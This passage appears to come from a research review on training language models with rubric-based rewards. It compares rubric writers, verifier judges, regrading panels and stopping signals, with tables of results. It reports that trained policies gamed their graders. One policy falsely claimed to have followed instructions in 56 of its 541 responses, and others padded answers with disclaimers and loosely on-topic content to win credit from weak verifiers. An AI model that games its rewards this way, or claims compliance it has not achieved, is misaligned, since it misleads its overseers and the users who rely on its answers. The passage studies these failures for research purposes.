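Differences in response length complicate the comparison. In a test with a limit of about 1,024 tokens per response, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. It had learned to write such long responses that 97% of them hit the limit. Without that limit, all five policies scored at least 0.296.

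Using two judges' ratings differently can also improve training without changing the rubrics. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with each judge alone scored 0.296 and 0.338, and one trained on the average of their ratings scored 0.307. Excluding the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised that last score to 0.347. Because the rubrics stayed the same, this gain must come from the verdicts or from how training used them. The final score is less than 0.01 above that of the better single judge.

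In a similar comparison, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with two kinds of judge. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with a fast judge that the paper calls a probe, and to 0.594 with an 8-billion-parameter model that took 10.7 times as long to produce the rewards. The rubric score doesn't measure requirements missing from the rubric, so this result concerns only the judges' verdicts.

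### Better criteria don't always train better policies

The opposite experiment keeps the same judge and changes the rubric writer. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write rubrics by imitating a stronger model. They then trained a second version with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response above the rejected one.

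The extra training made the rubrics less like those of experts. On instruction-following prompts, their F1 score fell from 46.3 to 38.1. This score combines the share of expert criteria that the generated rubrics included with the share of generated criteria that matched expert ones. But when Liu and Wang used each rubric writer to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, the policies averaged 56.6 with the original rubrics and 57.4 with the less expert-like ones. Both scored 76.0 on IFEval, up from 72.1. With direct preference optimization, the policies averaged 57.9 with the original rubrics and 57.4 with the less expert-like ones.

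These differences are too small to rank the rubric writers, but they show that much lower agreement with experts does not necessarily hurt the policy. One reason may be that the less expert-like rubrics used more criteria with graded scores, which produced fewer ties. Measuring how closely a rubric matches an expert's is therefore not a reliable substitute for training a policy on it.

Liu and Wang also give a clear example of verifier error. Their system and a rival, Rubric-ARM, both wrote a criterion requiring the response to contain the letter p at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. Liu and Wang's judge counted the letters with a short program and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the responses, and it chose the wrong one in all three repeats, whichever response came first.

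Training a policy on Rubric-ARM's rewards lowered its IFEval score from 72.1 to 63.4. After training, it explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 of its 541 responses, compared with one before training. Such claims look like a way to exploit a judge that can't count. But this run used Rubric-ARM's rubrics as well as its judge, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from wrong verdicts.

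### Fixed responses instead of trained policies

Testing rubrics and verifiers on fixed pairs of responses takes much less compute than training a policy for every combination, which makes larger grids practical. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) generated two sets of rubrics and had five verifiers apply both. They recorded how often the better response in a pair got the higher score, with half credit for ties.

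A model wrote the first set in a single attempt. The second set came from a longer procedure that tests each proposed criterion before keeping it:

1. A model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it slightly so that it no longer does.
2. The model writes another response from scratch, as good as possible but without meeting the criterion, then edits it so that it does.
3. A judge compares the responses within each pair. The criterion stays only if the judge prefers the version that meets it both times.

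The second pair guards against unnecessary criteria. Suppose a proposed criterion requires an answer to a simple question about prime numbers to have at least two reasoning steps. Editing a response to violate this criterion may remove its whole explanation, which makes the criterion look useful. But a fresh response can explain the answer well in one step, and splitting that step in two doesn't improve it.

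The table gives the results for four of the verifiers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming.

| Verifier | Rubrics from one attempt | Tested rubrics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.34% | 78.79% | 11.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.13% | 79.52% | 8.39 |
| Qwen3-Max | 72.02% | 79.60% | 7.58 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 77.74% | 80.81% | 3.07 |

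Better rubrics helped the weakest verifier most and reduced the gap between the best and worst verifiers from 10.40 points to 2.02. In *Soft-SVeRL*, the larger verifier's advantage likewise nearly disappeared with the true constraints. The interaction is more believable because it appeared in two such different experiments.

JudgeBench shows why it is hard to treat criteria and verdicts as separate causes of error. Its questions have definite answers, and a good rubric can contain the answer. In an example about prime numbers, one criterion is that the response selects option C, 29. A verifier with that criterion only has to compare two answers, whereas a verifier with a vague criterion has to solve the problem, so the better rubric also removes much of the opportunity for verifier error.

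Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can spot a bad criterion by reading the rubric. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. On HealthBench, it chose correctly 40% of the time from the text alone and 91% when it compared responses written to satisfy each version. Inspecting rubrics may therefore miss many criterion errors that comparing responses would reveal.

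The theory behind this method suggests a cheap estimate of the run missing from *Soft-SVeRL*. Yang and colleagues show that if training makes a policy satisfy its rubric completely while changing as little as possible, the result is the initial policy restricted to responses that satisfy the rubric:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{initial}}(y\mid x,\ y\text{ satisfies the rubric})$$

To estimate the result of training on R1's criteria with perfect verdicts, researchers could sample responses from Command R7B, have people identify those that meet every criterion, and check those responses with IFEval's rules. This would need far fewer verdicts than training. But real policies rarely satisfy every criterion, and the estimate would miss unusual responses that appear only late in training.

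Yang and colleagues trained some policies, but only with GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 29.1 before training, 31.9 after training with the single-attempt rubrics and 38.5 with the tested ones. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 40.2, 42.2 and 44.0. Better criteria helped both policies, but we can't tell from these runs whether the benefit would shrink with a different verifier, as it did on JudgeBench.

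Other studies of fixed responses vary only the rubric. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges compare 1,147 pairs of responses with no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or a human-written one. Systems that wrote their own rubrics were right about 58% of the time, and human rubrics raised accuracy by 27 points, to about 85%. The remaining errors, roughly 15%, include wrong verdicts, mislabelled pairs and rubrics that don't settle the choice. The researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap between self-written and human rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary prompts.

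*C2* used 300 examples that each had at least one good and one bad rubric. A Qwen3 verifier's accuracy was 74.7% with the good rubrics, 61.1% without a rubric, and 49.3% with the bad ones. However, GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one. Rubrics that led to the right choice were therefore more likely to count as good, so some of the difference in accuracy results from the sorting itself.

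A crossed design could also use fixed responses to measure how much of the possible improvement each combination of criteria and verifier captures. Liu and Wang sampled 16 responses to each IFEval prompt from an untrained model and used different rewards to select the best one. Selecting with IFEval's own checker raised the score by 14.6 points over a single response. Their learned reward achieved 67% of that gain, and the strongest competing reward achieved 41%. Adding another rubric or verifier to such a comparison requires only new verdicts on the same responses, so researchers could test many combinations and repeat each test. The comparison would still miss errors that a policy learns to exploit during training, such as a judge giving credit to a response because it claims to have followed the instructions.

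## Separating the two errors by regrading with stronger judges

On open-ended tasks, nobody has a list of the true criteria or a program to check them, so researchers can't run a full crossed design. Mahmoud and colleagues instead trained policies on ordinary rubrics, then had a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regrade the responses in two ways.

The panel first graded responses with the same rubric as the training verifier. If the panel finds that a response doesn't meet a criterion the verifier marked as met, the verifier is probably wrong, because both used the same rubric. The panel then compared the trained and untrained policies' responses without seeing the rubric. If it prefers the trained policy's responses when it uses the rubric but the untrained policy's when it doesn't, the rubric probably doesn't match what makes a response good.

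### Four runs, two verifiers and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific prompts from *RubricHub*, using groups of 16 responses. The medical rubrics had about 26 criteria each. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

They chose these verifiers after testing seven candidates on the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts per subject. For each candidate, the table gives wrong "yes" verdicts and wrong "no" verdicts as shares of all verdicts, where a verdict is wrong if it disagrees with the panel's majority vote.

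| Verifier | Wrong yes, medicine | Wrong yes, science | Wrong no, medicine | Wrong no, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

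Every candidate verifier wrongly accepted more criteria than it wrongly rejected. Assuming the responses met about 30% of the criteria, close to the panel's estimate for the untrained policy, $J$ was about 0.63 in medicine and 0.57 in science for the weak verifier, and about 0.82 and 0.84 for the strong verifier.

These figures are calculated as if the panel were correct. To check that assumption, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with about 3,200 expert labels per subject, on responses written by GPT-4 models. They report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on met and unmet criteria and is 100 for a perfect judge. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel members.

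The panel is therefore a somewhat better reference than the weak verifier, but the expert labels give no reason to trust it over the strong one. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. They agreed with the experts less often, so the three probably share some mistakes, as Kohli found for other panels, though some of the experts' labels may be wrong too.

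### How often new credit is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how verifier error changed during training with what they call the exploitation rate. For each window of training, they took the criteria that the training verifier had newly begun to accept and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=P(\text{all three panel members say no}\mid\text{the verifier newly says yes})$$

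With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel considered most of the newly accepted criteria in both subjects unmet. With the strong verifier, the rate showed no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

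A rise in the share of new credit that is wrong doesn't prove that the policy learned to exploit the verifier's errors, because the share also rises when real progress slows. Suppose a verifier previously rejected 1,000 criteria. On new responses, it accepts 90% of the criteria that are met and 8% of those that aren't. If the new responses meet 120 of the 1,000, it correctly accepts 108 and wrongly accepts about 70, so 39% of the new credit is wrong. If they meet only 40, the same verifier with the same error rates correctly accepts 36 and wrongly accepts about 77, so 68% of the new credit is wrong.

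The panel's scores are better evidence of exploitation. In the table, the panel score is the weighted share of criteria that all three members accepted. For the HealthBench scores, GPT-4.1 graded responses to 1,000 fixed prompts.

| Training step | Panel score, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
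| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, both scores eventually fell while the verifier's own reward kept rising. Random errors alone would mainly slow learning, so the fall suggests that the policy was learning to exploit systematic errors. The policy lost only about a fifth of its peak gain on HealthBench, though, and still finished with 62% of the gain achieved with the strong verifier.

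*MetaRubric* found a similar divergence with a different policy and a newer panel. It trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, then had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro regrade responses to separate test prompts. With both verifiers, the training reward rose while the panel's score fell.

### What the verifiers accept by mistake

To classify the mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 criteria that the training verifier had accepted and the whole panel had rejected, along with all four judges' explanations. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in one sentence without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three types. The table illustrates these types with the question about chest pain.

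| Type of mistake | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | "Says to call an ambulance and not to drive" | Only says to call an ambulance |
| Treating implied content as stated | "Asks whether the user takes any medication" | Says that some medications can matter |
| Matching the topic loosely | "Suggests chewing an aspirin" | Suggests taking a painkiller |

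In all three types of mistake, the verifier gives a response credit for being roughly on topic. A policy can exploit this by mentioning many relevant things without developing any of them. The verifier made the first type of mistake even though the grading prompt included an instruction to answer no if any part of a criterion was unmet.

The method can't identify cases where the panel was too strict. GPT-5.4 was on the panel and was instructed to explain why the verifier had been fooled.

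*MetaRubric* also tested the graders without relying on a panel's opinion. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses to remove the content that an accepted criterion required, leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still accepted 82.0% of these criteria, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only the generic statements, they accepted 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. GPT-5.5 may have left in some of the required content, but at least 82.0% of its edits would have to have failed for all of GPT-4o-mini's acceptances to be correct.

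### A signal for when to stop

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a stopping signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes responses with the rubric in its instructions. Researchers then compare the probability the policy gives these responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

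Here $C$ is the rubric and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, $\Delta$ is $\ln(0.4/0.5)$, or about −0.22. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. If $\Delta$ stops rising while the verifier's reward keeps increasing, the policy is probably learning something other than the rubric.

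In the weak medical runs, $\Delta$ peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ would have given a panel score at most 0.13 points below its maximum, on a 100-point scale. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest verifier reward would have given a score 0.45 to 1.81 points below the maximum, so $\Delta$ works as a stopping signal but improves the score only slightly.

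The within-run correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 across the four main runs. Any two quantities that rise together and then level off are strongly correlated, so this is weaker evidence than such high values suggest. The matching peaks are better evidence, though they come from only three runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues also checked that responses written with the rubric stayed good throughout training. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained policy's responses at 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak verifier never exceeded 0.38. The untrained policy could therefore meet most of the criteria when it knew what they were.

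The signal can't detect criterion error, because it measures progress towards meeting whatever criteria the rubric contains. $\Delta$, the panel's score and the verifier's reward all peaked near the end of training with the strong verifier, so none of them gave a reason to stop earlier.

### Judging without the rubric

For the second comparison, each panel member saw a prompt with one response from the untrained policy and one from the fully trained policy. It rated both responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities, then gave each an overall rating. Mahmoud and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the ratings.

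The regrading focused on the medical policy trained with the strong verifier, where wrong verdicts should matter least. On 500 prompts, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy 85.8% of the time, while judges without it preferred the untrained policy 78.4% of the time. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it, and the reverse happened on only eight.

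| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges found that completeness improved and that correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined. Since the same models gave opposite preferences with and without the rubric, a general bias for or against the trained policy can't explain the reversal.

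The judges preferred the untrained policy in all four runs, but less strongly with the strong verifier. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Better verdicts removed 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science. The remaining decline can't all be criterion error, because the strong verifier still made mistakes and the judges may have disliked the trained policy's style.

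### Rewarding what is present

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the remaining decline because they required many things to be present and few to be absent. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of this came from criteria that required a specific claim, such as an explanation of how blood changes during pregnancy. Criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

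| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires something to be present | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| – of which safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Penalises errors or unwanted content | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The policy improved on the criteria that carried most of the weight. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer with little medical knowledge. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

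This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared measurements for the same prompt across eight checkpoints, so differences in difficulty between prompts could not distort the result. The share of presence criteria met correlated with response length at 0.53, while the share of absence criteria met showed no correlation. But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if neither causes the other. Mahmoud and colleagues say that they have not shown causation and that testing it would require changing the rubrics.

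*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made such a change by adding one criterion to every medical rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, and coverage did not fall. That recovered 29% of the loss from training, so missing criteria probably cause part of the damage. However, the added criterion is close to what the appropriateness test measures. It also seems to have worked mainly by discouraging length, since a second judge reviewed a sample of its rejections of answers with added detail and considered 67% of them unjustified.

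### Whether the judges without a rubric are right

The second comparison reveals criterion error only if the judges' overall preferences are a good guide to quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts on criteria with experts' labels, but they did not report a similar check of its preferences between whole responses. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests medical second opinions from language models, reviews evidence that such a check is necessary, including a study in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI judges on the same cases.

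The judges also had some criteria even without the rubric. Two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. The judges were told to count false claims and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. A policy that makes three times as many claims with the same share of errors would therefore get a lower rating for correctness. This may be part of what happened, because meeting more presence criteria correlated with more false claims (0.20) but not with a larger share of false claims (−0.01). More false medical claims are still harmful, but they don't show that the policy's individual claims became less reliable.

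Language models do not generally prefer short answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost none in 21 judges, but it used one benchmark for this result and warned against generalising from it. If Mahmoud's judges normally favour longer answers, their preference for the untrained model's shorter responses is more convincing, though the judges' instructions could have reversed this tendency.

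Judges without a rubric can also disagree sharply with each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared scientific answers from an untrained policy and one trained on rubrics. Counting only clear decisions, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained policy 90.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.2% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have valued the trained policy's completeness more than it minded the repetition, since almost none of the answers it preferred passed when it checked them separately for redundancy. The reversal in medicine is not a universal result of training on rubrics. In creative writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained policy, and *RubricArmor* found that training on rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rates of all three of its policies in general chat.

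Studies with human experts don't show that one way of judging is always better. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys graded answers written at three levels of quality. The attorneys' direct comparisons recovered the order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' rankings better when it compared answers directly. But those answers improved or worsened in every respect, whereas Mahmoud's trained policy became more complete and less concise, which makes it harder to choose the better answer overall.

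*ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions from 75 fields, found that rubrics improved judging. Experts agreed with each other on 84% of comparisons between answers. The best judge fell 12.7 percentage points short of that level without a rubric and 9.6 points short with one.

### What the HealthBench gain can and can't settle

The policy's HealthBench score rose by almost half under the strong verifier, even though judges preferred the untrained policy. These results don't necessarily conflict, because HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight rewards responses for including something. A policy that learns to include more material can therefore score higher on HealthBench, just as it did on the training rubrics.

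Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the second comparison on HealthBench prompts and found a smaller effect in the same direction. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, conciseness fell by 1.38 and overall quality fell by 0.24. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy on 57% of the 718 prompts where both methods produced a majority winner. The smaller reversal is consistent with HealthBench being a better guide because it has a larger share of negative criteria, but responses to these prompts also grew less, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 2.8 on the training topics.

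A correction for length shows how much the HealthBench gain could depend on longer answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, uses the adjustment

$$s_{\text{adjusted}}=s-c\,(\text{length in characters}-2000)$$

with $c=7.84\times10^{-5}$ for HealthBench-Hard and $2.94\times10^{-5}$ for HealthBench Professional, a version based on clinicians' conversations. In the repeated comparison, the policy's score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 while its average response grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The first value of $c$ would turn this gain of 0.096 into a loss of about 0.01, and the second would leave a gain of about 0.06. Neither value was meant for the original benchmark, so this isn't a corrected result, but it shows that whether the policy improved depends on how much one minds longer answers.

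### Regrading compared with a crossed ablation

Regrading works on tasks without an oracle, including the open-ended ones where developers most need learned rewards. It also identifies individual wrong verdicts and tracks errors as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues could look for biases they had planted, but regrading can reveal natural ones that nobody expected. Judging without the rubric can also expose a requirement that no one thought to write down, whereas a crossed ablation such as the one by Dash and colleagues compares generated criteria only with a list researchers already have.

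But a crossed ablation measures how much the policy would improve with better criteria, which regrading can't. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the verifier between runs but never the rubrics, so they have no policy trained on rubrics that penalise padding and false claims. Their evidence for the effect of better verdicts is therefore stronger than their evidence about criteria. Dash and colleagues changed both the verifier and the rubrics, and tested every policy with rules that don't depend on a judge's preferences.

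The two studies also seem to disagree about which error matters more, but their measures are too different to compare directly. Dash and colleagues used subtraction to attribute most of the shortfall to the criteria, whereas in the overall ratings here, using better verdicts seems to have removed most of the decline in quality. IFEval doesn't score a response's length unless the prompt sets a limit, while Mahmoud's judges penalised padding heavily, and the weak verifier's policies wrote the longest answers.

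Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each policy only once. With 500 prompts, the 78.4% preference for the untrained policy has a standard error of about 1.8 points, but this doesn't include variation between training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained each policy three times, and the same judge's preference for the untrained policy in medicine had a standard deviation of 13.2 points across runs.

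Researchers could test the regrading method itself on Dash and colleagues' prompts. They could use the rules to measure how often the panel's verdicts on the true constraints are correct. They could also remove some of those constraints from the rubrics before training, then check whether judges without a rubric notice the resulting faults in the policy's responses.
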